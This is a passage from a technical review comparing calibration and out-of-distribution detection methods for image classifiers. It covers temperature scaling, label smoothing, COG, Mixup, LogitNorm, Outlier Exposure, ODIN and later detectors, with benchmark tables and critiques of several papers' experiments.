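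At each epoch, Wang and colleagues found the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test images. With label smoothing, this lowest ECE began to rise after about 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 and after about 100 on CIFAR-100, when the learning rate dropped. With more smoothing, the rise was larger and started earlier. They attribute the rise to the network having started to fit the hard images while the smoothed labels hold down its confidence on the easy ones.

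If overconfidence does no lasting harm, a loss that increases it might even be useful. Wang and colleagues tried one, which they call inverse focal loss:

Inverse focal loss = −(1 + p)^γ × ln p

One loss gives more weight to images that the network already classifies confidently. Before temperature scaling, it usually produced worse calibration than cross-entropy. After scaling, it had a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but not on the house-number dataset. No loss was best on every dataset, so the results support testing several losses after scaling more than they support any particular one.

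### Choosing when to stop

Temperature scaling also changes which epoch of an ordinary training run is best. Developers often keep the version of the network with the lowest loss on held-out images. Berta and colleagues argue that this gives too much weight to overconfidence, which scaling will remove anyway. They select for refinement error instead, the part of the loss that recalibration leaves behind, and estimate it as follows:

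1. After each epoch, fit a temperature on the validation set.
2. Record the validation loss at that temperature.
3. When training ends, keep the version with the lowest recorded loss.
4. Use its fitted temperature for later inputs.

The same images are used to choose the epoch and to fit the temperature. This is fairly safe because the temperature is a single parameter. In tests on tabular data, a more careful version with cross-validation did no better.

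Berta's team trained two networks on three image datasets, ten times each. The table gives the test cross-entropy after temperature scaling, so the two columns differ only in how the team chose the epoch.

| Dataset and network | Lowest validation loss | Lowest validation loss after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 |
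| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 |
| House numbers, Wide ResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 |

The loss fell by about 3% on CIFAR-100 and 2% to 4% on CIFAR-10, and hardly at all on house numbers. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose by about half a percentage point. The new rule usually picks a later epoch, when the network is more overconfident but better at separating the classes.

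On tabular data, the method lowered the loss on most datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller ones were too noisy to show a clear benefit. The gains are modest everywhere, but the method adds little computation because the training run is the same and each temperature is quick to fit.

### The case for changing the training

Other researchers have found that training-time methods keep an advantage. Mukhoti and colleagues reported that networks trained with focal loss were well calibrated without scaling, and that combining focal loss with temperature scaling gave state-of-the-art calibration. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' results on focal loss after scaling. Differences in the networks and the choice of γ could explain much of the disagreement, since a large γ can reduce accuracy and remove information about which images are hard.

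In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, Chidambaram and Ge (2023) study classes that overlap, meaning that the same input can belong to more than one class. They prove that if a network fits such data perfectly, its probabilities can stay far from the true ones at every temperature, and that training with a version of Mixup avoids this.

The theorem on temperature scaling has these premises about the data:

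- The K classes are about equally common.
- A fixed share of the classes each overlap with at least one other class, but with no more than a fixed number of them.
- Inputs are spread fairly evenly within each overlap.
- The training set is large compared with the number of classes.

It also has premises about the network:

- On every training example, the logit of the labelled class exceeds all the others by more than ln K.
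- The remaining logits differ from one another by no more than a constant, however many classes there are.
- The logit of the labelled class barely changes within a small distance of many of the training examples in the overlaps.

Chidambaram and Ge measure error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities for each input and the network's outputs. With high probability over the training set, this error is at least a constant times (v − 1/K) × ln K, where v is the share of an overlapping class that lies in the overlap. This bound holds even if the temperature is chosen with full knowledge of the true probabilities.

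### How overlap defeats a single temperature

For example, suppose two dog breeds look identical in photographs, so each photograph has a 50% chance of showing each breed. A network that has memorised one training photograph as breed A gives A a high logit and gives breed B the same low logit as "truck". By the third premise about the network, it does the same for similar photographs.

The right output is 50% for breed A and 50% for breed B. A low temperature gives breed A nearly 100%, and a very high one gives all K classes the same probability. Since breed B and "truck" have the same logit, any temperature that raises the probability of breed B raises that of "truck" equally.

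If all the logits except A's are equal, the best temperature gives A 50% and divides the rest equally among the other K − 1 classes. The divergence from the true probabilities is then ½ × ln(K − 1).

| Number of classes | Probability of A | Probability of B | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 5.6% | 1.10 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.51% | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.05% | 3.45 |

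The error grows with the logarithm of the number of classes, as in the theorem. Guessing uniformly has an error of ln K − ln 2, or 3.91 with 100 classes, which grows at the same rate up to a constant factor. This is what Chidambaram and Ge mean when they call temperature scaling asymptotically no better than random.

In this example, though, the network predicts A with 50% confidence and is right half the time, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. The divergence comes from the probability it assigns to trucks and other unrelated classes. The theorem therefore matters most to someone who uses the full list of probabilities, such as a doctor comparing several possible diagnoses. It does not rule out matching confidence to accuracy with a single temperature.

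It also does not cover every post-hoc method. Matrix scaling could learn to average the logits of A and B, which would give both breeds about 50% if the two classes overlap completely.

### Are the premises realistic?

Chidambaram and Ge measured the logit gap in networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers. On the CIFAR-100 training images, the largest logit averaged 18.6 and the second largest 5.5, a gap of 13.1 compared with the required 4.6. They also sampled random points around each training image and found that the average gap hardly changed, even at about the distance of the nearest training image from another class. They describe this as initial support for the premise, not proof.

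Neither check tests whether the remaining logits are close together. Measurements in the work on ODIN suggest that they often aren't. For a photograph of a dog, the "cat" logit was far above the vehicle logits. If a network ranks the breed that looks identical well above unrelated classes, a moderate temperature can give that breed a substantial probability. The theorem allows a fixed difference between the remaining logits, but ln 1,000 is only 6.9, so a difference of that size would greatly weaken the conclusion for realistic numbers of classes.

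The positive result for Mixup needs more assumptions. It applies to a version of Mixup that blends d + 1 training examples at a time instead of two, where d is the number of input dimensions. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so each blend would need 3,073 images. The proof also assumes that classes that don't overlap are far apart, that the blends cover nearly all possible inputs, and that overlapping classes contribute to the blends in a balanced way.

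Under these conditions, a point in the overlap can come from blending examples of both breeds, so the trained network assigns each breed a substantial probability. Its error therefore stays below a constant regardless of the number of classes. This guarantee is much better than one that worsens with ln K, but it does not make the probabilities exact. Chidambaram and Ge conjecture that ordinary Mixup, which blends two images at a time, is enough for real networks.

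### Temperatures that were too low

The experiments appear to confirm the theory by a wide margin, but there is a problem with the temperatures. As T grows, the cross-entropy approaches ln K, the loss from giving every class the same probability. The best temperature therefore cannot give a loss above ln K on the calibration set, and on similar test data the loss should exceed ln K only slightly, if at all.

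Chidambaram and Ge trained ResNeXt-50 networks until the networks fitted the training data perfectly. To make classes overlap in the image datasets, they paired the classes and changed some training labels to those of the partner class. In a separate test, they used two overlapping bell-shaped clouds of points in 300 dimensions. The table gives the average test cross-entropy.

| Data | ln K | Ordinary | Ordinary, scaled | Mixup | Mixup, scaled |
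|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clouds, most overlap | 0.69 | not reported | 4.30 | 0.82 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10, original labels | 2.30 | 2.21 | 2.01 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% changed | 2.30 | 6.57 | 5.95 | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| CIFAR-100, original labels | 4.61 | 6.02 | 5.50 | 2.46 | 2.45 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% changed | 4.61 | 8.78 | 8.02 | 3.54 | 3.54 |
| House numbers, 50% changed | 2.30 | 4.61 | 4.18 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

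In five of these six rows, the scaled ordinary network has a loss far above ln K, the loss from giving every class the same probability. The same is true in eight of the twelve settings tested, so the fitted temperatures can't have been the best ones.

The size of the improvements supports the same conclusion. When a network gives its chosen answer a probability near 1 on every input, almost all of its loss comes from its mistakes, and dividing the logits by T divides that loss by about T. Scaling lowered the loss by about 9% in all nine image settings, as a temperature near 1.1 would. Ordinary networks with such different losses should not all need the same small correction.

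A faulty optimiser most likely caused the small effect. Chidambaram and Ge followed the implementation by Guo and colleagues, and Berta and colleagues found that the optimiser's step size in existing implementations sometimes led to suboptimal results. Chidambaram and Ge instead argue that improving ECE would require a large T, which would not minimise cross-entropy. The comparison with ln K rules out this explanation in the eight settings, because a very large T would have lowered the cross-entropy as well.

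Another problem with the experiment on two clouds of points is that, at the greatest overlap, answering 50% for every point would have beaten both versions of mixup. The two classes are almost indistinguishable there, so the best possible loss is close to 0.69. Mixup had a loss of 0.82, and the version that mixes five points at a time had 0.74. The theorem also doesn't predict that temperature scaling fails here, since a high enough temperature gives the right answer when two classes fully overlap.

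An appendix to the paper also applies temperature scaling to the Mixup networks. Their cross-entropy fell by 0.01 at most. ECE changed by between −1.7 and +0.6 percentage points and was still 16.4% on CIFAR-10 with half the labels changed. The changes may have been small because Mixup had left little for a temperature to correct, or because the optimiser barely moved the temperature.

Mixup may still be better on this kind of data. On the image datasets its losses were well below ln K, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it was more accurate. But the networks it was compared with were unusually overconfident, because Chidambaram and Ge trained them without weight decay or data augmentation. Their CIFAR-10 network trained on unchanged labels had an ECE of 23.2% before scaling, compared with 4.6% for the ResNet that Guo and colleagues tested. Repeating the comparison with properly fitted temperatures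 would show how much of Mixup's advantage remains.

### Building the correction into training

A method from 2026 trains the correction and the network together. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026), in *Calibration in One Go*, treat part of the network as a calibrator and give it a lower learning rate than the rest. Both parts minimise ordinary cross-entropy on the same training images:

calibrator weights ← calibrator weights − λ_c × gradient

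other weights ← other weights − λ_f × gradient, with λ_c smaller than λ_f

The calibrator can be a temperature, a matrix or several extra layers. The recommended calibrator is the network's own final layer, which adds no parameters. The idea comes from games in which a leader moves slowly while a follower keeps adapting. In practice, the only change to ordinary training is one extra learning rate.

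Kalampalikis and colleagues trained 101-layer ResNets from scratch. "COG" in the table is their method with the final layer as the calibrator.

| Method | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, accuracy | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90.5% | 0.64 | 65.0% | 2.98 |
| Ordinary, temperature scaling | 90.5% | 0.38 | 65.0% | 1.78 |
| Label smoothing | 90.1% | 0.43 | 65.8% | 1.58 |
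| COG | 89.9% | 0.38 | 70.5% | 1.08 |
| COG with label smoothing | 89.9% | 0.38 | 72.7% | 1.31 |

On CIFAR-10, COG only matched temperature scaling, and matrix scaling had a lower loss than either, at 0.28. On CIFAR-100, where matrix scaling failed to converge, COG's loss was much lower. But COG was also 5.4 points more accurate, so better calibration accounts for only part of the difference.

The ordinary CIFAR-100 network was also a weak baseline. Berta and colleagues reached 73% accuracy with a much smaller ResNet, and its loss after temperature scaling was 0.98, compared with COG's 1.08. Their training recipe was different, so we can't tell from these results which method is better, but they show that ordinary training followed by scaling can do much better than it did in this comparison.

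The main comparison also does not rescale the COG and label-smoothed networks after training, so it shows the results a developer would get without a calibration set, but not whether COG makes a network easier or harder to correct.

COG's results on corrupted images were mixed. On corrupted CIFAR-10, it had a loss of 1.57, compared with 1.19 for temperature scaling and 1.03 for label smoothing. On corrupted CIFAR-100, its loss of 2.88 was lower than temperature scaling's 3.32 but higher than label smoothing's 2.54. Label smoothing's good results resemble those Minderer and colleagues found before scaling, when lower confidence happened to suit harder images.

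COG is more convenient than temperature scaling when one network performs many tasks. Kalampalikis and colleagues trained a network to recognise 40 attributes of faces, such as whether a person is smiling. Temperature scaling needed 40 temperatures, while COG needed no separate correction. The average loss was 0.21 with COG, 0.24 with temperature scaling and 0.23 with no correction.

### Detecting misclassified inputs

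Many users want calibrated confidence so that they can check the predictions most likely to be wrong. This works only if wrong predictions have lower confidence than right ones, which good calibration does not guarantee.

In the invented example with easy and hard images, the scaled ordinary network has 95% confidence on the easy images and 65% on the hard ones. A random correct prediction has a 73% chance of having higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. If stronger regularisation instead gave every image a confidence of 80%, as with the day and night photographs earlier, the ECE would still be zero, but that chance would fall to 50% and confidence would be useless for finding mistakes.

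In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) report that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for detecting misclassified images, because they often made correct and incorrect predictions harder to tell apart by their confidence. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that regularised training brings the logits of easy and hard images closer together.

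Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling usually has little effect on how confidence ranks predictions, so it is the safer choice here but is unlikely to help much. A developer who mainly wants to catch errors should measure how well confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones, rather than rely on ECE.

Accuracy may matter more than calibration when a person reviews a network's least confident predictions. Minderer and colleagues compared networks in this setting by adding up a penalty for each review and a different penalty for each uncaught mistake. One Vision Transformer had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 1.7%, and a smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 1.0%. The more accurate network had a lower total penalty at every combination of penalties and review rates they tried. Other pairs of networks gave similar results, except in a few cases where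 people reviewed most of the predictions.

### Data, retraining and accuracy

A training-time method that lowers accuracy by several points therefore needs a large benefit to justify it. The next table compares the drawbacks of the main methods. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points relative to ordinary training, or to ordinary early stopping in the second row. They come from the experiments above, which used different networks, so they indicate only the rough size of the effect.

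| Method | New training run | What the developer must choose | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | No | Nothing; T is fitted | 0 |
| Stopping by loss after scaling | No, if earlier versions are saved | Nothing | −0.2 to +0.5 |
| Label smoothing | Yes | Smoothing strength | −0.9 to +0.7 |
| Focal loss | Yes | γ | −13.7 to −0.2 |
| COG | Yes | One learning rate | −0.6 to +5.4 |

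Focal loss reduced accuracy the most. On the news articles, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 59.2% at the γ that Wang and colleagues chose for its low ECE. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 64.6% to 60.4%. A smaller γ would probably have reduced accuracy less but left more overconfidence.

Training-time methods don't need a calibration set to fit a temperature, but developers still need held-out examples to choose the method's strength, and the best strength varies. Among the values Wang and colleagues tried, the best amount of label smoothing was 0.01 for house numbers and 0.09 for CIFAR-100. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10, the best strength fell as more training data made the network more accurate. Small changes in strength sometimes raised ECE considerably.

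Each amount of label smoothing requires its own training run, whereas fitting a temperature on stored logits takes a fraction of a second. The temperature can also be refitted when the inputs change, provided that there are new labelled examples.

Retraining also requires the training data and full access to the network. A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually has neither, but it can fit a temperature with a few hundred or a few thousand of its own labelled scans. For a developer who is going to train a network anyway, label smoothing or Mixup adds little computation. The sensible test is to train one network with the chosen method and one without, then compare them after temperature scaling.

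## ODIN compared with training for out-of-distribution detection

ODIN can only use what a trained network has already learned. A developer who controls training can instead change the loss, the training images or the output layer to try to make the network respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar images.

### Training on images that belong to no class

The most direct approach is to show the network outliers, images that belong to none of its classes, and penalise it for being confident about them. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, call their version the confidence loss:

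Loss = average of −ln p_y over the training images + β × average of D over the outliers

D = −ln K − (1/K) × Σ_k ln p_k

p_y is the probability of the true class, and β sets the weight of the penalty. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and the network's output. D is zero when the output is uniform. For an outlier with logits of 4, 2 and 1, D is 0.74, and doubling the logits raises it to 2.26.

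The results of training depend heavily on the choice of outliers. Lee and colleagues trained a small network to separate two clouds of points on a plane, using 100 outliers. When the outliers came from a square 100 units wide, the network stayed overconfident in the empty space near the clouds. When they came from a square 40 units wide, it was confident only around the clouds and gave both classes about the same probability elsewhere.

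Real images that lie just outside the training data are hard to collect, so Lee and colleagues generate them with a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Each round of training has three updates:

1. Update the discriminator so that it separates real images from generated ones more accurately.
2. Update the generator so that its images look real to the discriminator but get nearly uniform probabilities from the classifier.
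3. Update the classifier with the confidence loss, using the generated images as outliers.

The table gives FPR95 for 13-layer convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Two of the columns are for networks that were also trained on photographs of house numbers as outliers. One learned to put the outliers in an extra, eleventh class, and the other was trained with the confidence loss.

| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | Extra class, house numbers | Confidence loss, house numbers | Confidence loss, generated images |
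|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 86.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 74.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 86.4% | 100.0% | 90.1% | 65.0% |
| LSUN scenes | 86.0% | 100.0% | 89.5% | 60.9% |

A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with house numbers as outliers learned to reject only house numbers. More varied outliers worked much better. When Lee and colleagues trained a house-number classifier with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, FPR95 was close to zero on TinyImageNet, LSUN and random noise, compared with 44% to 54% after ordinary training.

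The generated images helped on all three datasets, and accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.4%. After temperature scaling, ECE was also slightly lower, at 6.2% compared with 7.1%. But the detector still accepted most unfamiliar images. The method also used some unfamiliar data, since Lee and colleagues tuned β and the learning rate on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset.

Outlier Exposure (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2019) replaces the generator with a large collection of real images. It penalises the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output. This cross-entropy equals D plus the constant ln K, so the two penalties push the network in the same direction.

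*OpenOOD v1.5* tested Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100, using outliers from 597 ImageNet classes that were absent from the test images. Outlier Exposure reached an AUROC of 88.3% on unfamiliar images similar to CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet), compared with 80.3% for plain confidence after ordinary training. On dissimilar images, such as digits and textures, it reached 81.4%, compared with 77.8% for plain confidence, and some methods that used no outliers did better. The larger gain on similar images fits the pattern in the table above, because the outliers resembled the TinyImageNet photographs.

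### Fixing the length of the logit vector

Logit normalization, or LogitNorm, needs no outliers. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, start from the fact that a list of logits, z, has a length and a direction. The length is ‖z‖ = √(Σ_k z_k²). Multiplying every logit by a number s greater than 1 makes the vector longer without changing the prediction. The cross-entropy becomes:

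L(s) = −s × z_y + ln Σ_k exp(s × z_k)

Its slope is:

dL/ds = −Σ_k p_k × (z_y − z_k)

Here p_k is the probability of class k after scaling. If the network classifies the image correctly, z_y is the largest logit, so every difference in the sum is zero or positive. The slope is therefore negative unless all the logits are equal. This is why the logits grow, as described earlier.

LogitNorm removes this incentive by dividing the logits by their own length before the softmax:

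Loss = −ln [exp(z_y / (τ‖z‖)) / Σ_k exp(z_k / (τ‖z‖))]

Multiplying z by s also multiplies ‖z‖ by s, so the factor s cancels. Inside the loss, every logit vector has length 1/τ, where τ is a constant the developer chooses. The product τ‖z‖ acts as a temperature that varies between images. The table shows the two losses for a photograph of a cat, with τ = 1.

| Logits for cat, dog and fox | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm loss |
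|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1 | 0.170 | 0.773 |
| 8, 4, 2 | 0.021 | 0.773 |
| 40, 20, 10 | 0.000 | 0.773 |
| 4, 0, 0 | 0.036 | 0.551 |

The first three rows have the same direction, so only cross-entropy falls. To lower the LogitNorm loss, the network has to change the direction, as in the last row.

With τ = 1, the loss can't get close to zero, which can make training difficult. Wei and colleagues prove that the loss is at least ln(1 + (K − 1) × exp(−2/τ)), which is about 0.80 for ten classes at τ = 1. They therefore use a small τ, 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which gives the vectors a length of 25. They chose this value using random noise as the unfamiliar data.

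The normalisation applies only during training. To score a new image, Wei and colleagues use the softmax of the original logits, whose length can vary. They measured these lengths in a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the unfamiliar images. They also tried a simpler method that adds a penalty on logit length to ordinary cross-entropy. The FPR95 figures are averages over six unfamiliar datasets.

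| Training loss | Length, familiar | Length, unfamiliar | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.52% |
| Cross-entropy with length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.62% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.65% |

The penalty made all the vectors short, which did not help. With LogitNorm, vectors for familiar images were three times as long as those for unfamiliar ones, so length became a useful signal. The loss function does not guarantee this difference, so it is an empirical finding.

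Wei and colleagues describe the improvement in FPR95 as 33.87%, meaning percentage points. In their tables, FPR95 falls from 49.52% to 15.65%, a relative cut of about 68%. Two of the six datasets were cropped and resized LSUN images and a third was iSUN, and small versions of such images have contained faults that make detection easier. On the other three datasets, average FPR95 still fell from 58.2% to 22.8%. The gain was smaller for a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Its six-dataset average fell from 79.8% to 58.5%, and its FPR95 on scene photographs from Places365 hardly changed, from 81.1% to 80.2%.

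LogitNorm's effect on calibration depends entirely on whether temperature scaling follows.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | LogitNorm | Cross-entropy, scaled | LogitNorm, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 3.20% | 66.95% | 0.66% | 0.41% |
| CIFAR-100, ECE | 11.69% | 70.45% | 2.18% | 1.67% |

Before scaling, the LogitNorm network is extremely underconfident. With ten classes and a logit vector of length 1.48, its highest possible confidence is about 35%, although it classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A temperature well below 1 corrects this, and the confidence needs this scaling before users see it. After scaling, LogitNorm had a slightly lower ECE than ordinary training, unlike most of the regularised networks in the previous section, but differences of half a percentage point or less are weak evidence.

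### Learning a temperature for each image

*Generalized ODIN*, besides choosing the perturbation size from familiar images, changes the network's output layer. It computes each logit as a quotient:

z_k = h_k(x) / g(x)

The numerator, h_k, and the denominator, g, are both computed from the features in the layer before the logits. h_k measures how well the image matches class k. In the most robust version, it is the cosine of the angle between the image's features and a learned vector for the class, so it lies between −1 and 1. g is a single number between 0 and 1 that divides h_k for every class, so it works like a temperature that the network computes for each image. Training minimises ordinary cross-entropy on the quotient h_k/g.

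The idea comes from the definition of conditional probability:

P(class | familiar, image) = P(class and familiar | image) / P(familiar | image)

An ordinary classifier estimates the left-hand side, because all its training images are familiar. Suppose an unfamiliar image has a 10% chance of being familiar and a 9% chance of being a familiar cat. The classifier would output 0.09/0.10, or 90%, for "cat". The numerator, 9%, would be a much better detection score. *Generalized ODIN* therefore drops the denominator after training and scores the image by its largest h_k.

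For example, suppose a familiar image has a g of 0.1 and h values of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Its logits are 8, 1 and 1, and its confidence is 99.8%. An unfamiliar image has a g of 0.05 and h values of 0.3, 0 and 0, so its logits are 6, 0 and 0, and its confidence is 99.5%. The confidences are almost equal, but the largest h values, 0.8 and 0.3, are far apart.

Training does not guarantee that h and g will divide the work this way, because the network isn't trained on unfamiliar images. The method still often did well on small images. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, its FPR95 on house numbers was 23.0%, compared with 64.7% for ODIN. Both used a perturbation size chosen from familiar images. When Wei and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, LogitNorm did better than the method, with an average FPR95 of 15.65% compared with 25.24%.

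Like ODIN, the new layer detects new classes poorly when the images are in a familiar style. On DomainNet photographs of objects from new classes, its AUROC was 69.8%, almost the same as ODIN's and below that of plain confidence.

### Post-hoc detectors after ODIN

Post-hoc methods have also improved since 2017. ODIN uses the logits and their gradient with respect to the pixels. Most of the stronger detectors that followed also use the activations in earlier layers, which contain information that the logits lose:

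- **ReAct** caps unusually large activations in the layer before the logits, because unfamiliar images often produce them, and then computes the energy score.
- **ASH** sets most of the small activations in that layer to zero and adjusts the rest. **SCALE** rescales the activations for each image.
- **KNN** measures the distance between an image's features and those of its k-th nearest neighbour in the training set.
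- **GRAM** compares statistics of the activations in many layers with those of the training images.
- **Adaptive temperature scaling** keeps ODIN's idea of a temperature but chooses one for each image, using signals from intermediate layers.

None of the first five methods needs ODIN's backward pass, but some are still slow. In *OpenOOD v1.5*'s timings, ReAct added little to an ordinary forward pass, while ASH and KNN took far longer. KNN also has to store features from the training images, which take up memory and could expose private data. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines several scores with methods that cut off large activations, and reports better results than existing post-hoc detectors.

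### Results on the same benchmark

*OpenOOD v1.5* compares ODIN, later detectors and networks trained for out-of-distribution detection on the same tests. It excludes the faulty resized images from the original ODIN experiments. The table below gives AUROC. For the CIFAR-10 networks, "similar" images come from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and "dissimilar" images show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. ImageNet-200 contains 200 ImageNet classes. The LogitNorm figure for similar images on ImageNet-200 is calculated from an average in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025).

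| Method | CIFAR-10, similar | CIFAR-10, dissimilar | ImageNet-200, similar | ImageNet-200, dissimilar | ImageNet, similar | ImageNet, dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 88.03% | 90.73% | 83.34% | 90.13% | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| ODIN | 82.87% | 87.96% | 80.27% | 91.71% | 74.75% | 89.47% |
| Energy | 87.58% | 91.21% | 82.50% | 90.86% | 75.89% | 89.47% |
| ReAct | 87.11% | 90.42% | 81.87% | 92.31% | 77.38% | 93.67% |
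| ASH | 75.27% | 78.49% | 82.38% | 93.90% | 78.17% | 95.74% |
| KNN | 90.64% | 92.96% | 81.57% | 93.16% | 71.10% | 90.18% |
| LogitNorm | 92.33% | 96.74% | 82.66% | 93.04% | 74.62% | 91.54% |
| Generalized ODIN | 89.12% | 95.51% | 77.28% | 92.33% | 70.77% | 85.51% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.82% | 96.00% | 84.84% | 89.02% | not tested | not tested |

ODIN did worse than plain confidence on similar images in all three settings. It did better than plain confidence on dissimilar images for the two ImageNet networks, but several later detectors did better still.

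On CIFAR-10, training with LogitNorm gave an AUROC about nine points higher than ODIN's on both similar and dissimilar images, and it also beat every post-hoc detector. On ImageNet, ASH on an ordinary network gave the best results, while LogitNorm matched ODIN on similar images and scored two points higher on dissimilar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* suggests that the trained methods may need larger networks or longer training at this scale. The comparison may also understate their performance, because the benchmark only fine-tuned an ordinary network for 30 epochs when no official ImageNet network was available.

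Outlier Exposure was the best method in the table on similar images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, but the worst on dissimilar images for ImageNet-200. *OpenOOD v1.5* did not run it on the full ImageNet because outliers that do not overlap with the test images are hard to find. A developer whose classifier covers most everyday objects would have the same difficulty.

Unlike adding a post-hoc detector, these training changes usually lowered accuracy slightly:

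| Training | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, ImageNet-200 | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.25% | 86.37% | 76.18% |
| LogitNorm | 76.34% | 86.04% | 76.45% |
| Generalized ODIN | 74.46% | 84.56% | 74.85% |
| Outlier Exposure | 76.84% | 85.82% | not tested |

LogitNorm and Outlier Exposure changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, while Generalized ODIN's layer lowered it by one to three points. That loss is hard to justify on ImageNet, where Generalized ODIN also detected unfamiliar images less well than ODIN. LogitNorm requires changing only one line of the loss, whereas Outlier Exposure needs a second collection of images, and the confidence loss with generated images requires training a GAN alongside the classifier.

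### Detectors depend on how the network was trained

A post-hoc detector can be added to any suitable network, but it works better on some than on others. In the table above, ASH had an AUROC of only 78% on dissimilar images for CIFAR-10. Djurisic and colleagues tested a version of ASH on a DenseNet and got 96.6%. Different test images explain some of this gap, but the network probably matters too.

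Xiong and colleagues isolated the effect of training by comparing two versions of ResNet-50 from Torchvision, a widely used library of pretrained networks. Both have the same architecture, but the newer training recipe raised accuracy by almost five points and made several detectors much worse. The table gives AUROC on ImageNet, averaged over similar and dissimilar images. The last column shows the results after Xiong and colleagues retrained only the final layer of the newer network, without label smoothing or Mixup.

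| | Older recipe | Newer recipe | Newer recipe, final layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.18% | 80.92% | 80.31% |
| Maximum logit | 83.02% | 72.84% | 83.08% |
| ASH | 83.97% | 53.53% | 81.70% |
| KNN | 80.64% | 79.91% | 79.91% |

When networks were trained with one change at a time, most of the damage came from label smoothing and Mixup. Both lower the largest logit, and by a greater proportion on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the largest logit is 10 for a familiar image and 8 for an unfamiliar one. If the new recipe cuts the first by 40% and the second by 20%, they become 6 and 6.4, so the unfamiliar image now has the larger logit. ODIN also scores images by their logits, so it is likely to have the same problem.

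KNN hardly changed because it uses features, which label smoothing and Mixup affect less. For the same reason, retraining the final layer restored the maximum-logit score but did not improve KNN. Retraining this layer takes much less computation than training a new network because the features are computed only once, and 10% of the training images gave most of the benefit. It requires labelled training data and access to the weights, so someone who can only send images to a finished classifier cannot use it.

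*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. More accurate networks tended to be better at detection up to about 76% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50. Above that, detection got slightly worse as accuracy rose. The pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than the choice of either one alone.

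SCALE had the best average rank, but its results varied widely between networks. ReAct, ASH and SCALE all performed best, or nearly best, on the original recipe, which their developers had probably used for testing. GRAM ranked second and varied less, averaging only 1.7 points below its result on the original network.

That ranking for GRAM conflicts with *OpenOOD v1.5*, where its AUROC for an ImageNet ResNet-50 was 61.7% on similar images and 79.7% on dissimilar ones, well below plain confidence. Krumpl and colleagues also included digits and synthetic images, which are easier to detect. But averaging the *OpenOOD v1.5* figures with perfect scores on those two groups would give only 85%, while Krumpl and colleagues report about 90%. The two evaluations must have used different settings or code, so GRAM needs testing on the network in question before anyone relies on it.

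### Using a detector on a specially trained network

A developer can also apply ODIN to a network trained with one of the new losses. Wei and colleagues did this with T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0014. The figures are average FPR95 for a Wide ResNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, LogitNorm | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 49.52% | 15.65% | 79.82% | 58.35% |
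| ODIN | 40.32% | 12.95% | 70.71% | 58.13% |
| Energy | 26.82% | 19.14% | 70.87% | 65.46% |

LogitNorm improved all three scores, including ODIN, but ODIN helped much less on networks trained with LogitNorm. It lowered FPR95 by about nine points on the ordinary networks, but with LogitNorm it lowered it by only 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 on CIFAR-100.

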